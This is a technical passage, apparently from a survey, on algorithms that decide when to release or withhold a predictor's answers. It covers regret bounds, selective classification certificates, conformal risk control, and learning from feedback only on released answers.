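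A better choice of η shortens the wait. Sani, Neu and Lazaric's *Exploiting easy data in online optimization* sets η = ½√(ln C/C), where C is an upper bound on the default's total loss, and gives a cap of 2√(C ln C) on the regret to the predictor. C is rarely available in practice, according to the paper, but when the default is refusal, its total loss is exactly εT, so C is known. In the example C is 500, which gives η = 0.056 and cuts the wait to about 1,730 rounds. The cap on the regret to the predictor falls from about 420 to 111. This difference is important because even a perfect predictor can beat the default by only 500.

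The next table compares four learning rates at ε = 0.05, assuming errors come at a steady rate. The last column gives the highest error rate at which the predictor's weight still grows.

| η | Cap on excess errors | Rounds until half released, 2% error rate | Rounds until half released, 4.5% error rate | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.030 | 1.02 | 3,850 | 26,300 | 4.9% |
| 0.056 | 1.03 | 1,730 | 13,500 | 4.9% |
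| 0.1 | 1.05 | 760 | 8,100 | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 0 | never | 3.7% |

With η = ½, the wrapper starts at even odds and soon releases almost everything from the 2% predictor. But it eventually refuses nearly everything from the 4.5% predictor, which also meets the target. The refusals happen because a gain followed by an equal percentage loss shrinks the account (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99), and the shrinkage grows with the square of η. A user who expects an error rate well below ε can therefore choose a much larger η than the worst-case formula gives.

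The user can also get a faster start by accepting a higher cap. If the predictor starts at weight ½ instead of η, the same proof gives a cap of ln 2/η. At η = 0.03, the wait disappears and the cap rises from about one error to about 23. The cap still doesn't grow with the length of the run.

A fixed η caps the loss against the default over any number of rounds, but the best η for following the predictor depends on the number of rounds, T, which may not be known in advance. The doubling trick, which restarts with a lower η each time T doubles, would risk about one more error against the default at every restart. Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven (2014), in *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses*, instead adjust the learning rates each round according to the losses so far. This adds only a term of order ln ln T to the factor in their regret bound. Sani and colleagues adapted the technique so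 that their algorithm needs no advance bound on the default's loss.

### Why exponential weighting cannot do the same

Even-Dar and colleagues illustrate the problem with two experts, one that gains 1 in every odd round and one that gains 1 in every even round. After T rounds, the best expert, the worst expert and their average have all gained T/2. Exponential weighting falls behind all three by an amount of order √T, because it raises each expert's weight after a good round, just before that expert has a bad one.

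This trade-off provably applies to every *difference algorithm*. For two experts with gains of 0 or 1, such an algorithm sets its probabilities using only the difference between the experts' total gains. Exponential weighting and the original Prod are both difference algorithms. For every algorithm in this class, the worst-case regret to the best expert multiplied by the worst-case regret to the average is at least of order T. If one regret is constant, the other must be proportional to T, which means that the algorithm doesn't learn.

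The proof uses two sequences. In the first, the same expert wins every round. If the algorithm takes ρ rounds to raise that expert's probability from at most ½ to ⅔, it loses at least ρ/3 to the best expert. At least one of those rounds must raise the probability by 1/(6ρ) or more. The second sequence repeats the first up to that round and then alternates the winner, so that the probability keeps rising and falling by that amount. The algorithm then loses at least 1/(6ρ) in every pair of rounds, which adds up to order T/ρ, so this second loss is larger when the algorithm learns faster and ρ is smaller.

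With a fixed η and no weight-shifting, SafePredict also sets its odds using only a difference, εt minus the predictor's total loss. The theorem doesn't cover SafePredict, because a refusal always has a loss of ε rather than 0 or 1, but a similar sequence shows the same effect. Suppose ε = 0.05 and the predictor repeats a cycle of 19 correct answers and one error. SafePredict's odds return to even after each cycle and are highest when the error comes. Over a million rounds with the recommended η, it releases about 10 errors in excess of ε times the number of releases. D-Prod's excess can never be more than 1.39, because each cycle slightly reduces the predictor's weight.

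### Limits that apply to every algorithm

Even-Dar and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid the extra factor of √(log T) in the regret to the predictor while capping the loss against the default at a constant. Any algorithm with a regret of order √T to the best of two experts must, on some sequence, lose order √T to their average. Even an algorithm with a regret of √(T log T)/10 must lose at least order T^0.02 to the average. They left open whether the same holds with a larger constant in place of 1/10.

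Kapralov and Panigrahy (2010), in *Prediction strategies without loss*, showed that the total loss can be capped at a constant when the default is never betting. Over T rounds, for any small number Z, their algorithm loses at most 2Z√T against never betting, and has a regret of at most 14√(T log(1/Z)) to the better of two opposite strategies. If Z is a sufficiently high power of 1/T, the bound on the loss goes to zero as T grows, while the bound on the regret stays of order √(T log T). They also proved that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off by more than constant factors.

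The argument for the limit uses coin flips. Any algorithm that bets on a fair coin gains zero on average. Occasionally heads comes up so often that always betting on heads wins a great deal, and an algorithm with low regret to that strategy must then win too. Since its average gain is zero, it must lose on some other sequences. The same reasoning applies to refusal when a predictor errs at random at exactly the rate ε. A wrapper that gains from the predictor's lucky runs must lose something on the other runs.

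Kapralov and Panigrahy's algorithm tracks the lead of one strategy over another, giving recent rounds slightly more weight. It bets almost nothing until the lead is of order √(T log(1/Z)), then quickly moves to full confidence. With T = 10,000 and a cap of 0.01 errors, a wrapper using this algorithm would not release everything until the lead reached about 1,260. At ε = 0.05, even a predictor that never errs leads refusal by only 500 at the end of the run, so the wrapper would refuse practically every case. Raising the cap to one error avoids this and adds little loss.

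Like SafePredict, D-Prod responds slowly when a long-reliable predictor breaks down. After 10,000 correct answers at η = 0.03 and ε = 0.05, it takes about 400 consecutive errors to lower the release probability to one half. By running their method over many window lengths at once, Kapralov and Panigrahy add a guarantee that D-Prod lacks: for two strategies, the regret over recent windows of every length n above a minimum is limited to the order of √(n log T). The total loss against the default remains close to zero, though the constants in the window bound would matter for a burst of a few hundred errors.

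Koolen's *The Pareto Regret Frontier* characterizes exactly which pairs of regrets are possible when the loss is the absolute difference between prediction and outcome. A pair is on the Pareto frontier if no algorithm can improve one regret without worsening the other. A NeurIPS reviewer remarked that the full characterization covers only two experts. A wrapper has only two, but Koolen's result is for experts that make constant binary predictions, not for a default whose loss is always ε.

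All these results assume that the algorithm observes every expert's loss in every round. If it observes only the loss of the expert it chose, the trade-off is much worse. Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, proved that an algorithm with worst-case regret B to one of K experts over T rounds must have regret of at least order TK/B to some other expert. If B is constant, this second regret grows linearly with T.

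### Defaults that learn

The default's loss doesn't have to be fixed. The proof uses only the difference between the two losses in each round, so the default can be any strategy, including one that changes as it learns. Sani and colleagues built on this in (A,B)-Prod, which combines a learning algorithm A with a benchmark B. With the tuning described above, its expected loss exceeds the benchmark's by at most 2 ln 2 on any sequence. (Work on conservative bandits instead allows a loss of up to a fixed percentage of the default's.)

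The main purpose of (A,B)-Prod was to exploit easy data. In the experiments, the benchmark was a simple rule that always follows the expert with the best record so far, which does very well on some sequences and very badly on others. The learning algorithm was AdaHedge, a form of exponential weighting with good worst-case guarantees. The combination was tested on four sequences of 2,000 rounds. In two of them, the simple rule had constant regret, while AdaHedge's regret grew like the square root of the number of rounds. (A,B)-Prod settled at the simple rule's performance, but a version with an exponential update did about as badly as AdaHedge. When the simple rule failed, (A,B)-Prod soon moved its weight to AdaHedge. Because the sequences were hand-made, these tests mainly confirm that the choice of update matters as the theory predicts.

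Anderson and Leith (2019), in *Learning The Best Expert Efficiently*, suggest that later work has perhaps superseded the use of (A,B)-Prod to handle both random and adversarial losses, because exponential weighting with a suitable learning rate already handles both well. That doesn't affect its use as a safeguard. They study a case where a person decides each day when to leave for work, with a recommender system as the fallback. The aim is to do about as well as the person if their judgement is good, and no worse than the recommender's guarantee if it isn't. In one of their examples, the better of two fixed choices has zero regret, but exponential weighting and the original Prod both have regret of order √T because they keep giving some weight to the worse choice. Anderson and Leith's own method can reduce that weight to exactly zero once the gap between the choices is large enough.

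### Algorithms with predictions

Computer scientists study the same trade-off in *algorithms with predictions*, where an algorithm for a task such as caching or scheduling receives a learned hint that may be wrong. They usually measure performance by the *competitive ratio*, the algorithm's loss divided by the lowest loss possible with knowledge of the future.

A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10, but she doesn't know how long the season will last. If she rents for nine days and buys on the tenth, she never pays more than 1.9 times the lowest possible cost. If a forecast predicts a long season, she might buy on day 5 instead, for a total of 14. She then pays 1.4 times the minimum if the season lasts at least ten days, but 2.8 times the minimum if it ends on day 5, when renting throughout would have cost 5. If she buys on the first day, she pays the minimum if the forecast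 is right, but ten times the minimum if the season lasts one day. Trusting the forecast more improves her result when it is right and worsens it when it is wrong, just as a larger stake does for a wrapper.

An additive cap can carry over to this setting, because the usual definition of a competitive ratio ignores a constant extra cost. *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization* (Daniely and Mansour, 2019) uses this to protect a base algorithm with a known ratio. It extends Kapralov and Panigrahy's method to include a cost for switching between strategies, and treats the base algorithm as the expert to which the regret is almost zero. The combined algorithm keeps the base algorithm's ratio and also has low regret, over every interval, to the best fixed choice. For a cache that holds k pages, its cost is at most about 2 ln k times that of the best schedule in hindsight. Over a long enough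 stretch, its cost is also close to that of the best unchanging set of pages. The base algorithm has the same role as a wrapper's safe default, although the comparators here are fixed choices rather than learned hints.

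## How is a refusal threshold certified from past data?

SafePredict and D-Prod evaluate a predictor by its past performance, so in any given round they treat easy and hard cases alike. *Selective classification* separates them by giving each prediction a confidence score, such as the highest probability that a neural network assigns to any class. The wrapper refuses when the score is below a threshold. The user sets this threshold once, on calibration data, and doesn't need to observe outcomes after that, but must assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the calibration data.

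### Counting errors above a threshold

Suppose that the user fixes a threshold before looking at the calibration labels. It releases 1,000 of the calibration predictions, and 10 of these are wrong. The observed error rate is 1%, but the true selective risk could be higher if the sample was lucky. If the true selective risk is b and the cases are independent, the probability of k or fewer errors among n released predictions is

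Σ C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^(n − j), summed from j = 0 to k

This probability falls as b rises. The upper bound on the selective risk is the value of b at which the probability equals δ, the accepted chance of a misleading sample. With k = 10, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1.7%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of samples would contain 10 or fewer errors.

Geifman and El-Yaniv use this bound in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* and note that it is the tightest possible in this setting. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler formula that works for any bounded loss, gives 4.9% for the same counts.

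Certifying a strict target takes a lot of data. Even if the predictor makes no errors, certifying a selective risk of 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 released predictions, and certifying 1% takes 299. In the German breast-screening study, about 1 in 5,800 of the "normal" tags was wrong. Certifying a rate that low would take more than 17,000 tagged examinations with no missed cancers.

### Searching for a threshold

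In practice, users try many thresholds and keep the passing one with the highest coverage. Each test has up to a δ chance of passing a threshold that is too lenient, and these chances add up. If 20 thresholds were all slightly too lenient and each test used fresh data, at least one would pass by luck 64% of the time at δ = 0.05. Tests on the same data give correlated results, so the chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

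The simplest correction divides δ by the number of tests. The binomial bound grows slowly as δ shrinks, so the correction raises it only slightly. With ten thresholds, each test uses δ = 0.005, and the bound for 10 errors in 1,000 rises from 1.7% to 2.1%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search to keep the number of tests low. They sort the m calibration cases by score and test the middle score as a threshold. If the bound is below the target, they move to a lower threshold, and otherwise to a higher one. The search takes about log₂ m steps, or 15 for 25,000 cases, so each test uses δ/15. Their proof sketch treats each threshold as if the user had fixed it in advance. But the errors found at the first threshold determine the second, so the choice depends on the labels. A strict proof would have to count every threshold the search might have reached.

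*Learn then Test* avoids this gap by treating the search as multiple testing. For each threshold on a fixed list, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate exceeds ε, and it certifies the thresholds whose tests reject that hypothesis after a correction. One form of correction runs each test at the full δ instead of dividing δ among the tests. The user fixes an order, usually from the strictest threshold to the most lenient, and stops at the first test that fails to reject. This can certify a threshold whose error rate exceeds ε only if the test of the first such threshold in the order wrongly rejects, which happens with probability at most δ. The first threshold in the order must release enough cases for its test to be able to reject, which means at least 59 when ε = δ = 0.05.

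### The ImageNet result of 2017

Geifman and El-Yaniv's best-known result comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used about 25,000 images for calibration and about as many for testing, with δ = 0.001. Their abstract reports a guaranteed error rate of 2%, with probability 99.9% and almost 60% coverage. That figure is for the better of two networks on the easier "top-5" task, where an answer counts as right if the true category is among the network's five best guesses. Coverage was much lower when only the best guess counted ("top-1"):

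| Network and task | Coverage at a 2% target | Error rate on test images | Coverage at a 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, top-5 | 59.4% | 1.9% | 88.5% |
| VGG-16, top-5 | 53.5% | 1.8% | 82.6% |
| ResNet-50, top-1 | 25.9% | 1.6% | 48.8% |
| VGG-16, top-1 | 23.2% | 1.3% | 42.8% |

Both networks are now old, so these coverage figures are of historical interest only.

The published figures do not support the stated confidence of 99.9%. In the headline result, ResNet-50 released predictions for 59.4% of the calibration images and was wrong on 1.81% of those, or about 269 errors in 14,850. If the true error rate were 2%, about 5% of samples would contain so few errors, but 99.9% confidence requires that figure to be at most 0.1%. With δ = 0.001, the binomial formula gives a bound of about 2.2%, or 2.3% after the correction for 15 tests. All the other results in the paper show the same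 kind of discrepancy. A 2% certificate at 99.9% confidence would therefore need a stricter threshold, with coverage between 38% and 59% according to the paper's figures. The error rates on the test images don't depend on the certificate, and they stayed below the stated bound in all 38 settings.

### Why coverage falls short of the ideal

A certificate limits the error rate, but coverage depends on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real classifiers with an ideal one that releases every correct prediction before any wrong one. If the base predictor is right on 80% of cases, the ideal classifier makes no errors up to 80% coverage. At 90% coverage, its accuracy is 80/90, or 88.9%.

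They attribute the gap between this ideal and a real classifier to five sources:

- **Noise:** some cases are ambiguous, so even the best possible prediction is sometimes wrong.
- **A weak model:** the model gets cases wrong that a better one would get right.
- **Ranking errors:** the scores put some hard cases above easier ones.
- **Sampling error:** a finite dataset gives only an estimate of the threshold and the accuracy.
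- **Imperfect training and changes in the data:** the scores become less reliable after deployment.

Noise alone can create a large gap. In the toy problem used earlier to illustrate Chow's rule, answering everything gives 75% accuracy, so the ideal classifier would make no errors at 20% coverage. But because the labels are partly random, the lowest achievable selective risk at that coverage is 5%.

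Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap is at most the sum of these terms, but their printed definition of the weak-model term is flawed. Suppose every case belongs to class 1 with probability 0.4 and the model always predicts class 1. At 40% coverage, the ideal accuracy is 100% and the actual accuracy is 40%. Noise accounts for 40 of the 60 missing points. The weak-model term should account for the other 20, because always predicting class 0 would be right 60% of the time. But the printed definition compares the model's chance of being right with the probability of class 1. Both are 0.4, so the term is zero. Comparing the model's chance of being right with that of the best possible prediction would fix this.

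Calibration means adjusting scores so that they match the actual chance of being right. If the adjustment preserves the order of the scores, the wrapper releases exactly the same cases at any given coverage. A certified threshold therefore needs only a good ranking, unlike Chow's rule, which needs calibrated probabilities because its threshold is fixed at 1 − c.

Rabanser and Papernot tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, with three networks of different sizes. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw outputs by a constant, which can change the ranking slightly. It improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which reorders the predictions, reduced the gap the most. The gap widened in further tests with corrupted images and with tissue slides from another hospital.

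### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single answer. The *split* version sets its threshold on calibration data. With n calibration cases and a target error rate ε, the procedure is as follows:

1. For each calibration case, compute a score that measures how badly the true label fits, such as 1 minus the model's probability for that label.
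2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and let q be the score at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this is the 901st.
3. For a new case, compute the score of every possible label, and put a label in the set if its score is at most q.

The set then contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε, provided the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. Under that condition, the score of the new case's true label is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n + 1 scores. With n = 1,000, the chance that it ranks 901st or lower is at least 901/1,001, or just over 90%. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, though a bad model makes the sets large. It is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over cases and calibration samples.

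The user can turn these sets into a wrapper by releasing an answer only when the set has exactly one label. However, even with 90% set coverage, more than 10% of the released answers can be wrong. Suppose 500 of 1,000 cases get one-label sets and the other 500 get two-label sets. If the sets miss the true label in 100 cases, all of them with one-label sets, then 100 of the 500 released answers are wrong, an error rate of 20%.

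With only two classes, this is the normal result. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so unless some sets are empty, every miss is a wrong answer that the wrapper releases. In the toy problem, split conformal prediction at ε = 0.1 releases answers in 63% of cases, and 15.8% of those answers are wrong.

The guarantee limits joint error, the share of all cases in which the wrapper releases a wrong answer. A released answer is wrong only if its set misses the true label, so joint error is at most ε. Selective risk can be as high as ε divided by coverage. A user can choose a smaller ε to lower selective risk, but this usually makes the sets larger, so fewer have only one label. In the toy problem, a selective risk of 10% requires ε = 0.04, which reduces coverage to 40%.

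### Conformal risk control

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) presents the chance of missing the true label as one example of a *risk*, which is the average of some loss. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the conformal guarantee to any loss between 0 and a fixed maximum, provided that the loss never rises as the threshold rises. For losses between 0 and 1, it chooses the lowest threshold θ at which

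(total loss of the n calibration cases at θ + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

The added 1 is the largest possible loss, used in place of the new case's unknown loss. The expected loss of the new case is then at most ε.

This method applies directly to joint error because the loss is 1 if the wrapper releases a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, and raising the threshold can only turn released errors into refusals. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, the user picks the lowest threshold that releases at most 49 wrong answers.

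The proof compares this threshold with θ*, the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases, including the new one, is at most ε. Nobody can compute θ* in practice. The new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at θ* is at most ε. The actual threshold is calculated as if the new case had the largest possible loss, so it is never lower than θ*. Since the loss never rises with the threshold, the expected loss at the actual threshold is also at most ε.

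This guarantee holds on average over calibration samples, so a particular sample can give a threshold that is too lenient. In the example, the true joint error at the chosen threshold exceeds 5% for about 48% of calibration samples, usually by less than a percentage point. *Learn then Test* keeps the error rate at or below ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration sample. With δ = 0.05, a single test on the same 1,000 cases would allow only 38 released errors instead of 49, so coverage would be lower. An average guarantee may be enough for someone who sets thresholds for many similar systems, but a hospital that sets one threshold and uses it for years has more reason to want the high-probability guarantee.

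### Why selective risk breaks the proof

Selective risk can rise with the threshold. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 calibration cases score above 0.90, and 10 of them are wrong. Of those 200 cases, 80 score above 0.95, and 8 of the 80 are wrong. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 lowers joint error from 1% to 0.8%, because the wrapper releases two fewer wrong answers. But it doubles selective risk from 5% to 10%, because the wrapper also refuses 118 correct answers. This happens when a model's most confident predictions include a cluster of errors.

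To apply conformal risk control, the user must first write selective risk as an average loss per case. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) uses the same losses as SafePredict: 1 for a released error, 0 for a correct release and ε for a refusal. The average loss is joint error plus ε times the share refused, and it is at most ε exactly when selective risk is at most ε.

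Raising the threshold past a wrong answer lowers that case's loss from 1 to ε, but raising it past a correct answer increases the loss from 0 to ε. A threshold higher than θ* may therefore have a higher expected loss, so the last step of the proof fails. *Conformal Risk Control* shows that without the condition on the loss, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target.

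The same paper suggests replacing each case's loss with the highest loss it would have at the current threshold or any stricter one. The new loss never rises with the threshold, so the guarantee holds again, but the method works well only if the original loss already nearly had this property. The method is useless for selective risk, because a correct release now has the same loss as a refusal, ε, and no threshold can bring the average below ε. Adding the worst-case loss for the new case then raises the average above ε at every threshold, so the wrapper refuses everything.

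### Searching from the safe side

Several papers addressed this problem in 2026, including *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*. Standard conformal risk control takes the lowest threshold that meets the target, even if a higher one doesn't. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026), which is mostly about moving gradually from a safe policy to a new one, reverses the direction of the search. Its method, *generalized conformal risk control*, starts from the strictest threshold, lowers it, and stops just before the average loss, counting the worst possible loss for the new case, first exceeds ε. The chosen threshold and all stricter ones therefore meet the target on the calibration data.

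This is less cautious than averaging each case's highest loss. Different cases can have their highest losses at different thresholds, so their average can be well above the average loss at any single threshold.

Searching from the safe side doesn't restore the guarantee by itself. The chosen threshold depends on which of the n + 1 cases happens to be the new one, and the new case might be one that does badly at exactly that threshold. Prinster and colleagues therefore add two conditions:

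- **Smoothness:** a change in the threshold changes any case's loss by at most K times as much.
- **Stability:** replacing one calibration case with another moves the chosen threshold by at most s on average.

If the data are exchangeable and the strictest threshold always has a loss of at most ε, the expected loss on the new case is at most ε + Ks. If K is known, the user can set a lower target to keep the expected loss at or below ε, even when the threshold is unstable.

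### The medical question-answering experiment

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on MedLFQA, a collection of medical questions with reference answers. It contains 4,851 questions from four sources, including 3,047 consumer health questions from HealthSearchQA. They used an existing dataset in which GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered the questions and GPT-4o had split each answer into claims. GPT-3.5-Turbo had then judged whether the reference answer supported each claim.

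The wrapper gives each claim a confidence score and removes claims that score below a threshold. The loss for an answer is the share of its remaining claims that are false, or zero if no claims remain. Suppose an answer has four claims with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and only the first is false. The loss is 25% at a threshold of 0.5, rises to 50% at 0.75 and 100% at 0.85, then drops to zero at 0.95.

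The experiment compared generalized conformal risk control with *Learn then Test* and with standard conformal risk control applied to the highest loss of each answer, averaging results over 25 random splits of the data. The new method kept the average share of false claims at or below every target tested. It kept at least as many of the true claims as the other methods, and often many more. Some of its advantage over *Learn then Test* comes from its weaker guarantee, which holds only on average, while that of *Learn then Test* holds with high probability.

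The theorem gives only weak support for this application. The loss isn't smooth, because it jumps whenever the threshold passes a claim's score. Restricting thresholds to steps of 0.01 makes K finite, but K can still be as large as 100. With K at 100, the theorem keeps the excess below one percentage point only if replacing a calibration case moves the threshold by one step in at most 1% of replacements. The good results are therefore mainly empirical evidence, and they come from an old model's answers, graded by another old model.

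The experiment also controls something closer to joint error than to selective risk. An answer with no remaining claims counts as a success, so a filter can easily meet the target by removing every claim from most answers. If every answer contained only one claim, the loss would be exactly the joint error, and standard conformal risk control would be enough. The share of true claims kept corresponds to coverage.

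Generalized conformal risk control can't use the selective-risk loss described above. Refusing everything gives an average loss of exactly ε on the calibration cases, and the worst-case loss added for the new case pushes the average above ε. The search fails at its first step, so the wrapper always refuses.

### A guarantee for selective risk

Angelopoulos developed his result at the same time, and it covers selective risk directly. His wrapper uses the lowest threshold at which the selective risk on the calibration data is at most ε, with no added worst case. The guarantee depends on a different kind of stability, which compares two ways of setting the threshold for n + 1 cases. One uses all n + 1 cases to set a single threshold, and the other sets a separate threshold for each case using only the remaining n. If the second way raises the expected average loss by at most β, the expected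 loss of a new case is at most ε + β.

For selective classification, β depends on how far removing one case can move the threshold. With the cases sorted by confidence, let M be the largest number of positions the threshold can shift when any one case is removed. For ε below ½, β is at most 2(1 − ε)/(n + 1) times the expected value of M. The threshold is stable if the error rate clearly crosses ε at one point in the ranking. If the error rate stays close to ε over a long stretch, removing a single case can shift the threshold a long way.

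Angelopoulos's corollary bounds selective risk by ε + β. This doesn't follow from his theorem, because β limits the excess loss per case, while selective risk is measured per released case. The correct bound is ε + β/coverage, which at 50% coverage allows an excess of 2β instead of β. A cap on regret must likewise be divided by the number of released predictions.

Angelopoulos tested the method on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images, a ResNet-152 network and a target accuracy of 90%, and repeated the test on 100 random samples. He estimated β at 0.006 by resampling the calibration data, so even at 50% coverage the allowed excess error is only 1.2 percentage points. Accuracy was very slightly below 90% without correction and slightly above it when he lowered the target error rate by β. *Learn then Test*, with δ = 0.1, was much more conservative, and its results varied more between samples.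 The weak point of the corrected version is the resampling estimate, which he has not proved reliable.

Another result in the paper does not require an estimate of stability, but its bound is loose. It applies when the cases are independent, for any loss between 0 and 1 that is always zero at the strictest setting. With 1,000 calibration cases and 101 possible thresholds, the bound allows the expected loss to exceed ε by up to 7.5 percentage points. With 100,000 cases, it allows up to 0.8 points.

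Prinster and colleagues say that neither their result nor Angelopoulos's is a special case of the other. For the same target, their threshold is always at least as strict as his, and they describe their stability condition as generally easier to satisfy. His version is more useful for a wrapper that gives single answers because it can handle selective risk. A user who needs a guarantee that doesn't depend on stability still has to use a binomial bound or *Learn then Test* and accept lower coverage.

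The table compares the methods.

| Method | Error controlled | Type of guarantee | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial bound | Selective risk | High probability | Independent cases from one distribution; correction for the number of thresholds tried |
| Learn then Test | Any bounded loss, including selective risk | High probability | Independent cases from one distribution; correction for multiple tests |
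| Split conformal prediction, answering only on one-label sets | Joint error | Average | Exchangeable cases |
| Conformal risk control | Any bounded loss that never rises with the threshold, including joint error | Average | Exchangeable cases |
| Generalized conformal risk control | Bounded losses that vary smoothly with the threshold | Average, with an excess of up to Ks | Exchangeable cases; stable threshold; loss of at most ε at the strictest setting |
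| Angelopoulos's method for selective classification | Selective risk | Average, with an excess of up to β/coverage | Exchangeable cases; stable threshold |

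## What if outcomes are seen only for released predictions?

SafePredict and D-Prod receive the outcome of every case, including the ones they refuse, but many systems don't get outcomes for refused cases. If a chatbot withholds an answer, for example, the user can't say whether it was right. Without those outcomes, a wrapper can't detect that its predictor has improved, and a few early errors can make the wrapper refuse permanently.

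Suppose a wrapper releases an answer only while the error rate among its past releases is at most 5%. The predictor errs at random on 2% of cases, well within the target. If one of the first 19 answers is wrong, the observed error rate exceeds 5% and the wrapper stops. It never restarts, because the observed rate can't change without new releases. An error in the first 19 answers stops the wrapper in 32% of runs, and later errors stop it in some of the others.

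If the wrapper is refusing every case because of the predictor's bad record, it must release some answers anyway to learn whether the predictor has improved. Suppose it tests one refused case in 100 by releasing the answer. It needs at least 59 releases without an error to certify an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, which takes about 5,900 cases. If the predictor is still wrong 30% of the time, 100,000 cases produce about 300 released errors. These are only 0.3% of all cases (the joint error) but 30% of released answers (the selective risk), because the wrapper releases only tests.

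A cleverer schedule of tests can't remove this trade-off. Suppose the predictor is always wrong and the wrapper releases B errors on average over T cases. If we divide the cases into 2B equal blocks, the average block contains half a release, so at least one block has a probability of ½ or more of containing no releases. If the predictor becomes perfect at the start of that block, the wrapper has at least an even chance of releasing none of the block's correct predictions. With T = 10,000 and B = 50, the block is 100 cases long, and halving B doubles its length.

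### Apple tasting and bandits

Learning theorists call this kind of feedback *apple tasting*, after a taster who finds out whether an apple is good only by biting it. In the formal version, which *Apple Tasting* (2023) studies, a learner predicts 0 or 1 for each case and receives feedback only when it predicts 1. For a wrapper, predicting 1 means releasing the answer. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) credits the model to Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (2000) and gives spam filtering as a common example. Users rarely look at the messages a filter has removed, so they rarely correct those decisions. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) notes that the adversary knows outcomes the learner never saw, so the two have different histories.

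Earlier apple-tasting algorithms chose their tests at random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that a learner doesn't need randomness in the easiest standard setting, where some rule in a known set is always right. A wrapper around an arbitrary predictor has no such rule to look for.

In the related setting of *bandit feedback*, a learner sees only the outcome of the action it chose, just as a gambler sees only the payoff from the slot machine ("one-armed bandit") they played. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to refusal. Each expert, or "arm", combines a predictor with a rule for refusing. If the algorithm answers, it sees the label and can work out every expert's loss. If it refuses, it learns only the losses of the experts that would also have refused, which all equal a fixed loss c. The paper's algorithm, EXP3-ABS, has an expected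 regret of at most √(2(1 + c²)T ln K) for K experts over T rounds. The usual bandit bound grows with √K instead of √(ln K).

The result also limits the error rate, although Cortes and colleagues don't set a target for it. If c equals ε and one expert always refuses, a bound on the regret relative to that expert again bounds the excess errors. With 30,000 cases, 1,000 experts and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 647 excess errors, or 2.2 percentage points if the wrapper releases every prediction.

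### How ExAUL works

ExAUL is a wrapper for language models that learns from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each released answer. Lee, Jung and Park posted it in 2025 and revised it in 2026, under the title *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*. Its arms are H confidence thresholds, evenly spaced from 0, which releases everything, to 1, which refuses everything. ExAUL applies exponential weighting to them, and a round goes as follows:

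1. The wrapper draws a threshold at random according to the weights.
2. It releases the answer if the confidence score is at or above the threshold. The user then rates the answer.
3. The wrapper works out the loss for every threshold that would have made the same decision, and divides it by the total probability of those thresholds plus a small constant γ.
4. It multiplies each of their weights by e^(−η × adjusted loss).

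Up to a common scaling factor, the losses are the same as SafePredict's, except that the loss for a refusal is ε + 1/λ instead of ε. The extra 1/λ shrinks as λ grows.

Step 3 is what Lee, Jung and Park call *feedback unlocking*. Suppose that an answer has a score of 0.8 and the drawn threshold is 0.6. The wrapper releases the answer and the user marks it wrong. Every threshold up to 0.8 would have released the same answer, so all of them incur the loss. If the drawn threshold is 0.9, the wrapper refuses, and every threshold above 0.8 incurs the refusal cost. The wrapper then learns nothing about the thresholds that would have answered. (The method leaves some information unused. A refusal always costs the same, so one rating actually settles the loss of every threshold, as in EXP3-ABS.)

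Dividing by the probability corrects for how rarely the wrapper observes a given outcome. It also lets the wrapper escape permanent refusal. While the wrapper refuses, the refusing thresholds keep losing weight and the others don't, so the chance of a release slowly rises. Suppose the chance of a release is 1 in 1,000, with the published settings for 30,000 cases and ε = 0.05. Each refusal raises the odds of a release by about 0.08%. Releasing a wrong answer then cuts the odds to about a sixth of their value, and restoring them takes about 2,100 refusals.

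### From regret to an error rate

The lemma that turns regret into a bound on the error rate compares the wrapper with the threshold that always refuses. Write N for the number of releases and V for the number of released errors minus εN, which the paper calls the selective-risk violation. Always refusing has a violation of zero. Subtracting its total loss from the wrapper's gives (λV − N)/(1 + λ), which is at most the regret R to the best threshold. Rearranging gives

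V ≤ (N + (1 + λ)R)/λ

The lemma holds for any learning algorithm and any sequence of cases. Lee, Jung and Park set λ = √T, so the extra term N/λ is at most √T.

They then prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, ExAUL's regret is at most

4√(T ln H) + (1 + √(T/ln H)) ln(2/δ)

This holds even if an adversary picks each question after seeing the wrapper's earlier decisions. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of thresholds, so that number matters little. Without feedback unlocking, the corresponding bound for 1,000 thresholds and 30,000 cases is larger than the number of cases, so it gives no useful guarantee.

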